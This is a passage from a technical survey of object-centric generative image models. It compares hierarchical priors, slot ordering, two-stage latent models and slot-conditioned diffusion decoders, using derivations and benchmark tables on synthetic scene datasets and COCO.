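The global latent consists of all the $z_\ell$, and its prior is $\prod_\ell p(z_\ell|z_1,\dots,z_{\ell-1})$. Each factor is Gaussian, but its mean can depend on the earlier draws in complicated ways, so the product can have many separate peaks. For example, an early draw could determine which of two layouts is used, and later draws could fill in positions that suit it.

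StructDRAW modifies ConvDRAW's procedure in two ways. It adds up features on the 4 by 4 grid instead of pixels, leaving strokes and shading to the renderer. It also has an interaction layer, a fully connected network that mixes information from all the cells before each draw. Convolutions alone connect only neighbouring cells, so information needs several steps to cross the image.

StructDRAW is autoregressive, like the GENESIS prior, but its steps don't correspond to objects. Four steps were enough for scenes with ten digits, whereas a model that generates one object per step needs at least ten. An early mistake can still affect later steps, but there are fewer steps for it to affect.

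### The training objective

The ELBO for this model has three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z^s|x)}[\log p(x|z^s)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z^g|x)\,\|\,p(z^g)) - \mathrm{KL}(q(z^s|x)\,\|\,p(z^s|z^g))$$

The last term is an average over values of $z^g$ drawn from the encoder. The global latent is not used for reconstruction, because the decoder receives object latents that come from the image. Information in $z^g$ increases the middle term and reduces the last, since a global latent that predicts the objects well leaves less for the object latents to encode separately. In MNIST-4, the four classes add $4\ln 7 = 7.78$ nats under the best independent prior. With a global latent, they can add 1.95 nats to the middle term and nothing to the last.

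A learned prior over objects adapts to whatever the encoder produces, so it does not push the encoder to use few boxes or fit them tightly. Jiang and Ahn therefore add auxiliary KL terms that compare the encoder's output with fixed distributions. One gives presence a low probability, which favours explaining the scene with few objects. Others favour tight boxes near the centre of their cells and pull the appearance and background latents toward a standard Gaussian. SPACE uses one independent prior both to shape the encoder's decomposition and to generate samples, whereas GNM uses the fixed distributions only in training and samples new scenes from $p(z^s|z^g)$.

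An ablation in a related model shows how much such terms matter. *Generative Scene Graph Networks* (Deng, Zhi and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSGN, which adds a third layer for the parts of objects. On scenes with one to four objects, GSGN counted the objects correctly in 99.8% of images. Without the auxiliary terms, it did so in 25.0%, while the ELBO stayed the same to two decimals. The model had switched on nearly every available box, so it was right only when there were four objects.

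Subtracting these non-negative terms from the ELBO gives a looser lower bound on $\log p(x)$, so GNM trains on a valid bound once its warm-up is over.

The warm-up is necessary because the background network can learn to draw the whole scene. It is active from the first training step, while most boxes start switched off and draw badly when they are on. Early in training, GNM counters this by making each box responsible for 90% of every pixel it covers. It also multiplies the background's auxiliary KL by 50 at first and lowers the factor to 1 over 50,000 steps. GNM raises the weight on the global latent's KL from 0 to 1 over the first 100,000 steps, so the object latents become meaningful before the model learns to generate them.

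### Scenes with exact rules

Jiang and Ahn designed Arrow Room, MNIST-4 and MNIST-10 to have dependencies that a person can check. In Arrow Room, the arrow is always closest to the camera and points at the uniquely shaped object. The other two objects have the same shape, and all the colours are random.

MNIST-10 places ten digits in four quadrants. Clockwise from the top left, the quadrants contain the classes {0, 1}, {2, 3, 4}, {8, 9} and {5, 6, 7}. The groups {0, 1} and {8, 9} have random positions, but the positions within one group's quadrant match those in the other's. The other two groups have no such constraint. The generator also swaps diagonally opposite quadrants at random, so a model has to learn several layouts without mixing them.

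The table shows S-Acc and the log-likelihood on MNIST-10 in nats.

| Model | S-Acc, Arrow Room | S-Acc, MNIST-10 | S-Acc, MNIST-4 | Log-likelihood, MNIST-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 0.976 | 0.824 | 0.984 | 10,450 |
| GENESIS | 0.092 | 0.000 | 0.296 | 9,560 |
| ConvDRAW, 4 steps | 0.176 | 0.000 | 0.048 | 10,544 |
| ConvDRAW, 8 steps | 0.420 | 0.000 | 0.604 | 10,590 |
| VAE | 0.036 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 10,031 |

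GNM's lead over the other models is far larger than the sampling error, which is about 0.02 for its MNIST-10 score of 0.824. A single wrong digit makes a scene invalid, so if digits failed independently, that score would mean each digit was right about 98% of the time.

ConvDRAW with four steps has a log-likelihood 94 nats higher than GNM's on MNIST-10, but its S-Acc is zero. Its samples were also easier to recognise as fake, as a classifier needed 1,200 training steps to separate them from real images, compared with 2,760 for GNM's.

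The comparison has some weaknesses. Jiang and Ahn could not get GENESIS to separate objects with its official settings, so they changed its learning rate, replaced GECO with a fixed KL weight of 10 or 15, and removed a decoder layer. The models also differ in size. On the digit scenes GENESIS has 13.9 million parameters, GNM 2.9 million and ConvDRAW 1.5 million, so GNM was larger than ConvDRAW but much smaller than GENESIS.

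ConvDRAW also does much better with a higher KL weight $\beta$. Jiang and Ahn tested this on a mixture of MNIST-4 and MNIST-10 scenes, where the model has to match the number of digits to the right set of rules.

| Model | KL weight | S-Acc | Classifier steps | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM, 4 steps | 1 | 0.692 | 5,279 | 10,693 |
| GNM, 8 steps | 1 | 0.852 | 6,639 | 10,692 |
| GNM, 8 steps | 2 | 0.960 | 3,599 | 10,693 |
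| ConvDRAW, 8 steps | 1 | 0.004 | 1,759 | 10,775 |
| ConvDRAW, 8 steps | 10 | 0.880 | 1,759 | 10,479 |

With a weight of 10, an unstructured model follows the rules more often than GNM does at its default settings, so comparisons at a weight of 1 overstate the advantage of GNM's structure. But the higher weight lowers ConvDRAW's log-likelihood by 296 nats, while GNM reaches 0.960 with almost no loss in likelihood. GNM's samples become easier to tell from real images when its weight rises to 2, which fits the usual trade-off between matching the prior and drawing sharply.

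### The mismatch moves up a level

GNM's most informative experiment removes StructDRAW and gives $z^g$ a standard Gaussian prior. The lower layer still has objects, and they still share a global latent.

| Model | S-Acc, Arrow Room | S-Acc, MNIST-10 | Log-likelihood, MNIST-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 0.976 | 0.824 | 10,450 |
| GNM with a Gaussian global latent | 0.784 | 0.096 | 10,437 |
| GNM without the interaction layer | 0.656 | 0.128 | 10,442 |
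| ConvDRAW with an interaction layer | 0.844 | 0.104 | 10,406 |

On MNIST-10, the Gaussian version of GNM produced valid scenes less than a tenth of the time, although its log-likelihood was only 13 nats lower. A two-layer hierarchy is therefore not enough to learn these rules. A flexible prior without objects is not enough either, since ConvDRAW with an interaction layer did about as badly on MNIST-10 and slightly better than the Gaussian GNM on Arrow Room.

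The distance between the generated and the encoded objects shows why the upper prior matters:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q(z^s)\,\|\,p(z^s)) \le \mathrm{KL}(q(z^g)\,\|\,p(z^g)) + \mathbb{E}_{q(z^g)}\left[\mathrm{KL}(q(z^s|z^g)\,\|\,p(z^s|z^g))\right]$$

Here $q(z^s|z^g)$ is the distribution of the encoder's object latents among images that share a given global latent. The right-hand side is the KL divergence between the joint distributions of both layers, and marginalizing out $z^g$ cannot increase that divergence.

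Under an independent prior, the left-hand side cannot fall below the total correlation. With a global latent, the second term on the right can come close to zero if $z^g$ determines everything the objects share. The remaining term is $\mathrm{KL}(q(z^g)\|p(z^g))$, the same mismatch between aggregate posterior and prior that an ordinary VAE has, so the hierarchy has moved the problem from the objects to the global vector.

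The problem is easier to solve there, because the entries of $z^g$ have no fixed meaning and training can arrange the codes to suit the prior. But a Gaussian prior can still have holes. The random swaps in MNIST-10 divide the scenes into separate groups of layouts with nothing valid in between, so a draw that lands between two groups may produce a quadrant with digits from both. StructDRAW can place a separate peak on each group. Jiang and Ahn did not measure the mismatch, so this explanation is inferred from the scores.

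The second term also matters because, when GNM generates images, it takes the most probable value of every object latent instead of sampling it. This can hide mistakes. Suppose a digit lies on the border between two cells, and the global latent gives one cell a 60% chance of drawing it and the other 40%. Independent draws would switch on exactly one of the two cells 52% of the time, while taking the most probable values does so every time.

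Jiang and Ahn also fixed $z^g$ and drew $z^s$ repeatedly. The layout stayed the same, while the style of the digits or occasionally the colour of an object changed. The global latent therefore seems to hold almost all the information about a scene, and taking the most probable objects probably adds little to S-Acc. They show only example images, so we can't tell how often random draws would break a rule.

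Editing one object's position latent in an Arrow Room scene moves only that object, while moving gradually through the global latent space changes the arrow's position and direction together, so it keeps pointing at the same ball.

### Slots have no order

GNM's bounding boxes fail on some scenes. On Objects Room, GNM split the scenes into stripes that mixed parts of objects with parts of the wall, and Wang and colleagues report rectangular artefacts even in its reconstructions. Slot-VAE keeps the two layers but represents each object with a slot and a free-form mask.

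To generate a scene, Slot-VAE draws $z^g$, turns it into an image-sized feature map and runs slot attention on that map. A small network converts each slot to a Gaussian over an object latent, and a decoder turns each latent into a layer and a mask. For inference, a convolutional network extracts features from a real image, and slot attention divides them into slots in the same way.

The difficulty is the KL term that compares the inferred objects with the generated ones. In GNM, the third inferred cell always corresponds to the third generated cell. But slot attention returns its slots in random order, so slot 3 may be a ball in the inferred set and the arrow in the generated set. The KL between the two sets has no definite value until their slots are paired, and seven slots can be paired in 5,040 ways.

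Pairing objects with the wrong priors can make the KL very large. Suppose two objects are each described by one number with standard deviation 0.1, one centred at +1 and the other at −1. If the prior generates exactly these two distributions in the same order, the KL is zero. If it generates them in the opposite order, each object adds $2^2/(2\times 0.1^2) = 200$ nats, for a total of 400, even though the generated scene is perfect. If the order changes at random between training steps, the penalty does too.

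SRI matches the slots explicitly. Slot-VAE instead uses one slot-attention module for both inference and generation, with the same weights and the same random starting values. If the feature map from $z^g$ is close to the one from the image, the same starting slot should usually settle on the same object in both, though this can fail, especially when two slots compete almost equally for an object.

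Sharing the starting values is also consistent with the ELBO, because one can treat them as an extra latent that the encoder draws from the prior's own distribution, which adds a KL of zero. To sample a new scene, the model draws fresh starting values, and the order no longer matters because the decoder treats all slots alike.

Wang and colleagues tested each part of this design on Arrow Room.

| Version | FID | S-Acc |
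|---|---|---|
| Slot-VAE | 60.3 | 0.94 |
| Separate weights and starting values | 215.5 | 0.00 |
| Shared weights, separate starting values | 142.1 | 0.05 |
| Fully connected network instead of slot attention for generation | 289 | 0.00 |
| Transformer instead of slot attention for generation | 182.1 | 0.03 |

The fully connected network outputs the generated slots in a fixed order for a given $z^g$, so they rarely match the random order of the inferred slots, and training diverged. The transformer started from the same random values as the inferred slots and matched their order well, but the objects it produced were very blurry. Matching the order is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the decoder must also receive generated slots that resemble those inferred from an image. This is easier when the same module produces both.

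Emami and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler way to fix the order, learning a separate starting value for each slot, with a modified slot-attention encoder on ShapeStacks. The method was very unstable. Over three training runs, the foreground ARI was 0.82, 0.36 and 0.05, and the FID was 79, 97 and 263. The best run nearly matched SRI's average.

### What the global vector contributes

SRI also has a global latent. Emami and colleagues removed this latent, SRI's learned object order and its auxiliary loss in turn to measure what each contributed. They judged 100 samples per model on ShapeStacks, counting a sample as valid if all the blocks in the tower touched each other.

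The version of the full model used for these tests produced valid towers 72.0% of the time. This fell to 31.7% without the global latent, 43.7% without the step that puts the inferred slots in the prior's order, and 61.3% without the auxiliary loss. Removing the global latent caused the largest drop, partly because the ordering method depends on it. Without a summary of the input, the prior cannot generate a similar scene to match the slots against.

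A cleaner test is to add a global latent to GENESIS-V2 and change nothing else. The FID improved from 107.4 to 84.5, and the share of valid towers rose from 59% to 66.3%. The latter had a standard deviation of 10.7 points over three runs, so the gain in structure could be due to chance. SRI, which also learns an order, reached 80.7%.

Modelling relations helps most when the original prior is worst. EfficientMORL, an earlier slot model with an independent prior, had an FID of 244.0 on CLEVR scenes with up to six objects. When Emami and colleagues used it only to extract slots and trained SRI's two-layer prior on top, the FID fell to 48.9. On the same data, GENESIS-V2 had an FID of 61.0 and SRI 54.4. This improvement was smaller because the objects in these scenes hardly depend on each other and GENESIS-V2 could already model most of what they share.

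### Boxes and slots compared

Wang and colleagues compared GNM and Slot-VAE with the three sequential models.

| Model | Objects in the lower layer | FID, Objects Room | FID, ShapeStacks | FID, Arrow Room | S-Acc, Arrow Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | Boxes | 51.6 | 49.3 | 11.2 | 0.97 |
| Slot-VAE | Slots | 34.9 | 50.0 | 60.3 | 0.94 |
| SRI | Slots | 48.4 | 70.4 | 123.3 | 0.18 |
| GENESIS-V2 | Slots | 52.6 | 112.7 | 111.8 | 0.20 |
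| GENESIS | Slots | 62.8 | 186.8 | 173.8 | 0.11 |

Slot-VAE has the best FID of the slot models on all three data sets and is the only one that reliably follows the Arrow Room rule. SRI also has a global latent, but its S-Acc is only 0.18, so a global latent doesn't guarantee valid scenes in a slot model either.

GNM is still the better model on Arrow Room, where the objects have simple shapes that fit well into boxes. Its FID there is about a fifth of Slot-VAE's. The two models' S-Acc scores differ by only three images out of 100 per model, too few to show which model is better.

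On the other two data sets, GNM's FID is misleading. On ShapeStacks it is practically the same as Slot-VAE's, but GNM's foreground ARI is only 0.37, compared with 0.80 for Slot-VAE, and its samples contain cubes made of two pieces in completely different colours. Either these artefacts barely affect the FID, or Slot-VAE makes other mistakes that worsen its FID just as much. A model that planned the movement of blocks would have trouble with GNM's split cubes, because it would count each one as two objects.

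Slot-VAE also finds objects almost as well as ordinary slot attention, which cannot sample scenes. *Compositional generative models* (Wang, 2026) reports an ARI of 0.79 for Slot-VAE and 0.81 for slot attention on Objects Room, 0.80 for both on ShapeStacks, and 0.97 and 0.98 respectively on CLEVR. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs.

Two groups separately judged GNM and GENESIS by hand on Arrow Room and got similar S-Acc scores. Jiang and Ahn reported 0.976 for GNM and 0.092 for GENESIS, and Wang and colleagues reported 0.97 and 0.11. The agreement suggests that the rule is clear enough for different judges to apply consistently. Wang and colleagues avoided S-Acc on Objects Room and ShapeStacks, where it is less obvious what counts as a correct scene. All the data sets in these comparisons are synthetic.

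Slot-VAE's objective departs further from the ELBO than GNM's does. It adds an auxiliary penalty toward independent slots and multiplies the KL of the global latent by 0.01 on Objects Room and by 0.1 on the other two data sets. With a larger weight, $z^g$ tended to collapse to the prior. Because the weight is below 1, the objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the likelihood. The penalty on the mismatch between $q(z^g)$ and $p(z^g)$ also shrinks by the same factor, which could leave larger holes in the global latent space. Wang and colleagues report no log-likelihoods, and they allow either a Gaussian or a StructDRAW prior at the top, depending on how complex the images are. Their ablations vary the slot matching but not the global prior, so they don't show whether Slot-VAE's S-Acc would collapse with a Gaussian prior, as GNM's did.

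### Objects made of parts

A hierarchy can also have more levels. *Generative Hierarchical Models for Parts, Objects, and Scenes* (Deng, Zhi and Ahn, 2019) organises a scene as a tree and infers it from the top down, so that a description of a whole object helps to identify its parts. GSGN develops this idea with a root vector that summarises the scene and has a standard Gaussian prior, a next level of objects, and leaves that are primitive parts. Each connection in the tree has a presence variable and a pose, which specifies how to rotate, scale and move the child within its parent, and removing an object also removes its parts.

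The prior over a node's children depends only on the appearance vector of that node:

$$p(z) = p(z_{\text{root}})\prod_{v} p(z^{\text{pose}}_v|z^{\text{appr}}_{\text{pa}(v)})\,p(z^{\text{appr}}_v|z^{\text{appr}}_{\text{pa}(v)})$$

Here $v$ runs over the nodes below the root that are present, and $\text{pa}(v)$ is the parent of $v$. The formula omits the presence variables, which follow the same pattern. As in GNM, siblings are independent given their parent.

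GSGN uses this prior for inference as well as sampling. For each latent, it multiplies the learned prior by a distribution that a module from SPACE computes from the image alone. When one part hides most of another, the image gives little evidence and the prior supplies what usually goes there. Deng and colleagues tested this on 3D scenes of objects with one to three parts. In images where some part had fewer than 100 visible pixels, GSGN counted the parts correctly 95.9% of the time, compared with 85.7% for a version that didn't multiply by the prior and 12.2% for SPACE tuned to find parts. Learning which parts go together can therefore improve inference, even though clear images can be parsed without it.

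The evidence for GSGN's sampling is weaker. Deng and colleagues show samples with plausible spacing and overlap, while SPACE's samples are almost always empty because its prior gives presence a low probability. But they report no S-Acc for the samples, and the number, types and positions of the objects in their data are random, so there are few relations between objects to learn. Relations between parts are stricter, since the data contain only ten types of object. GSGN reproduced many of these types and also generated new combinations of parts, which Deng and colleagues count in its favour. In density-based generation these combinations are errors, because they have zero probability in the data. Whether they are useful depends on whether one wants new examples of the same world or objects that the world might have contained.

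### Stronger decoders and the missing prior

Wang notes that Slot-VAE divides scenes into objects only if its decoder is simple, and that a simple decoder may not scale to real photographs. Slot-VAE also uses a fixed number of slots, so in a scene with few objects, the spare slots may encode parts of the background or of a complex object. Wang suggests a penalty that keeps unneeded slots inactive, much as GNM's low presence probability discourages extra boxes.

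Later work has concentrated on the decoder. SlotAdapt, from *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025), adds new attention layers to a pretrained diffusion model so that it can generate images from slots. It also pools the slots into one vector, for example by averaging them, and feeds that vector to the layers that normally receive text. The model can reconstruct a real image closely and edit it by changing individual slots. *Slot-RAE* (2026) trains a slot-conditioned diffusion model from scratch on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so its results can't be due to earlier text-to-image training. It finds objects at least as well as earlier models and is better at reconstructing images and composing new ones from slots.

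SlotAdapt also has a vector for the whole scene, but it computes that vector by pooling the object slots, whereas GNM generates the objects from its scene vector. The pooled vector can help the decoder keep the lighting or background consistent, but it can't be used to choose which objects belong together, because the slots must exist before it can be computed. A diffusion decoder conditioned on slots is a powerful model of images given the objects, but inventing a scene also requires a distribution over sets of slots.

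## Learning the density after the structure

A model can learn its slots first and the distribution over sets of slots later. One trains the encoder and decoder, freezes them, encodes the training images, and fits a separate generative model to the resulting sets of slots. To make a new image, one samples a set of slots from the generative model and decodes it.

Freezing the encoder simplifies the problem. The average loss of the latent model is

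$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}[-\log p(z)] = H(q(z)) + \mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)),$$

and a frozen encoder fixes the entropy $H(q(z))$. Training can then lower only the KL divergence, the mismatch behind prior holes. In the earlier example with clusters at +1 and −1, the standard Gaussian has a loss of 1.42 nats and no model can get below −0.19. The difference is the 1.61 nats of mismatch. Aneja and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues also started from frozen VAEs, but they corrected a Gaussian prior, whereas two-stage methods train a complete generative model on the latents.

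Learning the prior later has another advantage for object models. GENESIS-V2 and SRI learn slots and prior together, and strong relations between the objects in Arrow Room seem to have degraded their slots. A prior learned after the encoder is frozen can't affect the slots.

### The two-stage VAE

Dai and Wipf (2019), in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, explain why a VAE tends to neglect the distribution of its images. Images fill only a thin part of pixel space. A picture of a grey disc on a black background may have 4,096 pixels, but two numbers are enough to locate the disc. Let $d$ be the number of pixel values, $r$ the number of directions in which the images really vary, and $\gamma$ the variance of the Gaussian decoder. When a VAE reconstructs almost perfectly, its loss per image is approximately

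$$\tfrac12 (d-r)\ln\gamma$$

plus terms that stay bounded as $\gamma$ shrinks. The decoder contributes $\tfrac12 d\ln\gamma$, because a narrower Gaussian gives the correct pixel values a higher density. The KL term adds $-\tfrac12 r\ln\gamma$, because the encoder has to specify $r$ latent entries more and more precisely.

For photographs, $d-r$ is very large. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 pixel values. If 64 latent entries describe it, reducing both $\gamma$ and the squared reconstruction error by 1% improves the loss by about 61 nats. Removing all the mismatch from Hoffman and Johnson's largest VAE would have improved its loss by 9.5 nats.

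A model's loss can therefore keep falling once it has found the right set of images, even if it gives them the wrong frequencies. Dai and Wipf compare this to principal component analysis, which can find the plane that contains the data without learning how the data are spread over it. When $d = r$, the large term vanishes, and they prove that only the true distribution then reaches the best possible loss.

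Their remedy is to create a problem in which $d = r$. A trained VAE uses about $r$ latent entries to describe an image and fills the rest with noise of variance 1, which the decoder ignores. Its latents therefore spread in every direction of the latent space. A small latent VAE, with its own latent $u$, trains on them with the usual objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{q'(u|z)}[\log p'(z|u)] - \mathrm{KL}(q'(u|z)\,\|\,p(u))\Big]$$

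Sampling draws $u$ from a standard Gaussian, then $z$ from $p'(z|u)$, then $x$ from the image decoder. A plain autoencoder can replace the image VAE only if its latent has almost exactly $r$ entries. With more entries, its codes may lie on a thin surface because it adds no noise, and the latent VAE would face the original problem again.

Dai and Wipf report these FID scores, averaged over ten runs:

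| Model | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One VAE, learned $\gamma$ | 54.5 | 60.0 | 76.7 | 60.5 |
| Two-stage VAE | 12.6 | 29.3 | 72.9 | 44.4 |

The latent VAE has only three-layer networks, so the improvement takes few extra parameters. Dai and Wipf also trained both VAEs jointly, and the result was no better than the image VAE alone. They argue that joint training diverts the extra parameters to reconstruction. This is good evidence that training the two separately matters. The gain on MNIST is smaller than it looks, since a single VAE with a different output layer already scored 16.6. The gain on CIFAR-10 is small, presumably because the decoder limits quality there.

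### Discrete codes and latent diffusion

The latent model can be much more flexible than a small VAE. One approach makes the latents discrete, so that a transformer can generate them in the way a language model generates words. The vector-quantised VAE, or VQ-VAE, encodes an image as a grid of vectors $z_e$ and replaces each with the nearest entry $z_q$ of a learned codebook. Wu, Lee and Ahn (2024), in *Neural Language of Thought Models*, give its loss as

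$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z_e]-z_q\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert z_e-\mathrm{sg}[z_q]\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction and $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the bracketed quantity as a constant. The middle term moves codebook entries toward the encoder's outputs, and the last keeps the outputs near the entries. Picking the nearest entry has no useful gradient, so training copies the gradient at $z_q$ to $z_e$.

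This loss contains no learned prior. Under a uniform prior, an 8 by 8 grid with 512 possible codes has a KL of $64\ln 512 = 399$ nats for every image, so the KL gives the encoder nothing to optimise. The prior comes afterwards, when an autoregressive network learns to predict each code $k_i$ from the codes before it by minimising

$$-\sum_i \log p(k_i\,|\,k_1,\dots,k_{i-1}).$$

Each factor assigns a separate probability to every code, so it can have many peaks. GENESIS-V2 had to cover three possible next digits with one Gaussian, but a factor over discrete codes can give each digit a third of the probability and give none to anything in between. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* recounts that DALL-E used a large transformer of this kind to generate image codes from text.

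Latent diffusion keeps the latents continuous. It adds noise to a latent $z$ from a frozen autoencoder, as other diffusion models do to an image, and trains a network to predict the noise $\epsilon$ from the noisy latent $z_t$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z,\,c,\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

The network learns $q(z)$ unless it is given a condition $c$, in which case it learns the distribution of $z$ given $c$. The loss then has no term for how often each $c$ occurs. Text-to-image systems don't need that term because the user types the prompt, but a scene generator does when $c$ is a set of slots.

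### Rendering a chosen set of slots

*Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose* (Singh, Deng and Ahn, 2021) uses slots where DALL-E uses words. Its model, SLATE, turns an image into discrete codes, extracts slots from the codes with slot attention, and trains a transformer to predict each code from the earlier ones and all the slots. The transformer's loss is the sum above, with each term also conditioned on the slots. SLATE trains the image codes, slots and transformer together, so it keeps the two-stage recipe's strong decoder but has no separate prior.

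Earlier slot models decoded each slot separately and blended the layers. When the slots come from different photographs, the result looks like patches pasted over each other. In SLATE, each new code depends on every slot and on the image so far, so the decoder can fit objects to their surroundings. On ShapeStacks, the FID of composed images fell from 155.7 for ordinary slot attention to 51.3 for SLATE, and on CLEVR it fell from 63.8 to 41.6. People preferred SLATE's images 78% and 85% of the time, respectively. SLATE's reconstructions can be less accurate, though. On CLEVR, their squared error rose from 29.6 to 50.0 while their FID improved from 56.0 to 37.4, so the images looked more realistic but matched the input less closely.

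To compose a scene, Singh and colleagues gather the slots from all training images, group similar ones by k-means clustering, choose some clusters and take a random slot from each. When position matters more, they suggest grouping slots by how much their attention maps overlap. Someone has to choose between the two groupings for each data set.

*Object-Centric Slot Diffusion* (2023) introduced latent slot diffusion (LSD), which replaces the transformer decoder with a latent diffusion model and takes one slot from every cluster. *SlotDiffusion* (2023) also uses a diffusion decoder and rejects slots whose masks overlap too much.

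### The missing distribution over slots

Generating a scene $x$ with slots $s$ requires both factors of

$$p(x,s) = p(x|s)\,p(s).$$

SLATE, LSD and SlotDiffusion learn $p(x|s)$ but not $p(s)$. *Improving Viewpoint-Independent Object-Centric Representations through Active Viewpoint Selection* (2024) describes LSD as learning a "prior", but this is a distribution over image latents given the slots, not $p(s)$.

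A clustered library defines a crude distribution over sets of slots. It reproduces how slots vary within each cluster and treats the draws as independent. If the clusters for MNIST-4 were the four quadrants, the library would be the best independent prior from earlier, with 0.29% of class combinations valid. If each slot were instead drawn from the whole library, regardless of quadrant, about one scene in 3,700 would be valid. Rejecting every scene with two digits in the same quadrant would bring the rate back up to 0.29%. This overlap test adds one relation by hand, but the rule that connects the digits' classes is still missing.

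A better decoder cannot supply that rule. Given slots for 3, 8, 5 and 6, a faithful decoder draws an invalid scene, and a decoder that changed the 8 to a 4 would be ignoring its input. In training, the decoder only reconstructs an image from that image's own slots, so a set assembled from four images may lie as far from the training data as a latent in a prior hole.

One could get compatible slots indirectly by sampling an image from an unconditional diffusion model and running slot attention on it. The image model would then provide the density, and the slots would only describe a scene it had already generated.

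### Reusing slots from photographs

Recent work has made slots from real photographs much easier to recombine. *Slot-Guided Adaptation of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (Akan and Yemez, 2025) introduces SlotAdapt, which adds layers to the pretrained image generator Stable Diffusion and keeps the original model frozen. A loss pulls the attention maps of the added layers and the slot attention maps toward each other. On COCO photographs, this loss raised the mean best overlap, which compares each object's mask with its best match, from 31.5 to 35.1, but slightly lowered the foreground ARI (×100), from 42.3 to 41.4.

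Nguyen, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment*, decoded slots one at a time and found that earlier models often produced textures or incoherent objects, even when the full set of slots reconstructed the photograph well. Information about one object had spread over several slots, and the decoder had never received a lone slot in training.

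Part of the trouble comes from the softmax in the decoder's attention. At each image location, the weights on the slots must add up to 1, even if no slot is relevant there. With a single slot, the weight is always 1. Nguyen and colleagues' model, CODA, adds 77 register slots that are the same for every image, and these take up attention that would otherwise go to an irrelevant object. If the registers all score 0 at some location, a single object slot that also scores 0 gets a weight of 1/78, or 1.3%, while one that scores 6 still gets 84%.

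In COCO experiments with fine-tuned attention layers, adding the registers raised the foreground ARI (×100) from 37.0 to 46.0. Nguyen and colleagues compiled the FID scores below, which cover reconstructions of COCO photographs, COCO scenes made from randomly mixed slots, and images made from single slots on VOC, a set of photographs that usually show one main object.

| Model | Reconstructions | Mixed slots | Single slots |
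|---|---|---|---|
| LSD with Stable Diffusion | 35.5 | 167.2 | 189.8 |
| SlotDiffusion | 19.5 | 64.2 | 94.9 |
| SlotAdapt | 10.9 | 40.6 | 47.7 |
| CODA | 10.7 | 31.0 | 27.6 |

SlotAdapt and CODA reconstruct about equally well, so CODA's advantage is that its slots are more reusable. CODA's mixed scenes still have worse FID than its reconstructions, possibly because the decoder handles unfamiliar sets of slots badly, because random sets don't resemble the scenes in COCO, or both. The mismatch with COCO would worsen FID even with a perfect $p(x|s)$, because a random mixture can combine things that never appear in the same photograph.

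CODA also uses a contrastive loss. It replaces half of an image's slots with slots from another image and trains slot attention to make the resulting denoising error large. This loss raised the foreground ARI from 46.0 to 47.5 but worsened the FID of mixed scenes from 29.3 to 31.0. Nguyen and colleagues note that careless mixing can leave out the background or combine incompatible objects. They reduce the risk by starting slot attention from the same random values in both images, so the swapped slots are more likely to fill complementary roles.

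SlotAdapt and CODA remove, replace and add objects convincingly, but all the slots in these demonstrations come from existing photographs. Both models recombine inferred parts rather than sample the contents of a new scene.

### A prior over object codes

Wu and colleagues learn the missing distribution with their Neural Language of Thought Model (NLoTM). They first train an object autoencoder with discrete codes, then freeze it and fit an autoregressive transformer to the codes.

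NLoTM divides each slot into blocks and gives each block its own codebook, shared by all the slots. A block can then specialise in one property, such as colour. Five colours and five shapes take ten entries this way, whereas a single code per slot would need 25, one for each combination. The model replaces each block with its nearest code after every round of slot attention, so the slots converge on an explanation of the image that the codebooks can express.

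The latent model flattens the blocks of all the slots into a sequence and predicts one code at a time. Generating a scene with $N$ slots of $M$ blocks takes $NM$ steps, whatever the image resolution. The frozen decoder then renders the scene.

Slot attention returns objects in random order, but this is only a small problem for a discrete prior. Suppose each of the 28 kinds of digit in MNIST-4, defined by class and quadrant, has its own code. The first code has 28 equally likely values. It determines which three digits remain, so the second code has three possible values, the third has two, and the last is certain. The total entropy is $\ln 28 + \ln 3 + \ln 2 = 5.12$ nats, of which $\ln 7$ comes from the scene and $\ln 24$ from the order. A prior that learned these probabilities would produce only valid combinations. In practice, the transformer has to learn the remaining choices for every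 possible order.

Wu and colleagues tested the prior on 2D Sprites, images of flat coloured shapes in which exactly one object has a property that no other object shares. They inspected 128 samples per model by hand. The patch-code model has a transformer prior over codes for small image patches and uses the same final image decoder as NLoTM.

| Share of valid scenes | VQ-VAE | Patch codes | NLoTM |
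|---|---|---|---|
| 3 objects | 28.9% | 75.8% | 75.0% |
| 4 objects | 21.9% | 62.5% | 66.4% |
| 4 objects, textured background | 19.5% | 30.5% | 42.2% |

The standard error is about four points, so NLoTM has a clear advantage only with textured backgrounds. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because NLoTM can put the background in a separate slot and describe its texture with a code, while patch codes mix objects and texture. FID doesn't reflect much of this difference. On the textured scenes, the VQ-VAE scored 58.1 and NLoTM 58.5, although NLoTM's samples were valid about twice as often.

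On rendered CLEVR scenes with complex textures, NLoTM had an FID of 84.5, compared with 112.8 for patch codes and 225.1 for GENESIS-V2. Its codes also supported inference. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier to find the odd object out, then tested it on shapes and colours left out of its training. It was right 99.1% of the time with NLoTM's codebook vectors, 67.6% with a similar model's continuous slots, and 26.7% with discrete patch codes, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

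NLoTM samples unseen scenes, unlike the slot-conditioned diffusion models. Its experiments cover only synthetic images, and more than half of its samples on textured backgrounds still broke the rule. SlotDiT, a more recent world model, learns a density over trajectories of slots instead of single scenes.

### When the latents are hard to model

A drawback of separate training is that reconstruction does not require latents that are easy to model. If an encoder for MNIST-4 numbers the 100 possible places of each digit in reading order, the mirrored positions follow simple formulas. Another encoder could number the places in a random order. A decoder could invert either numbering, so the reconstructions would be equally good, and the entropy and total correlation of the codes would be the same. But with the random numbering, the latent model would have to memorise 100 unrelated pairings for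 each of the other three digits.

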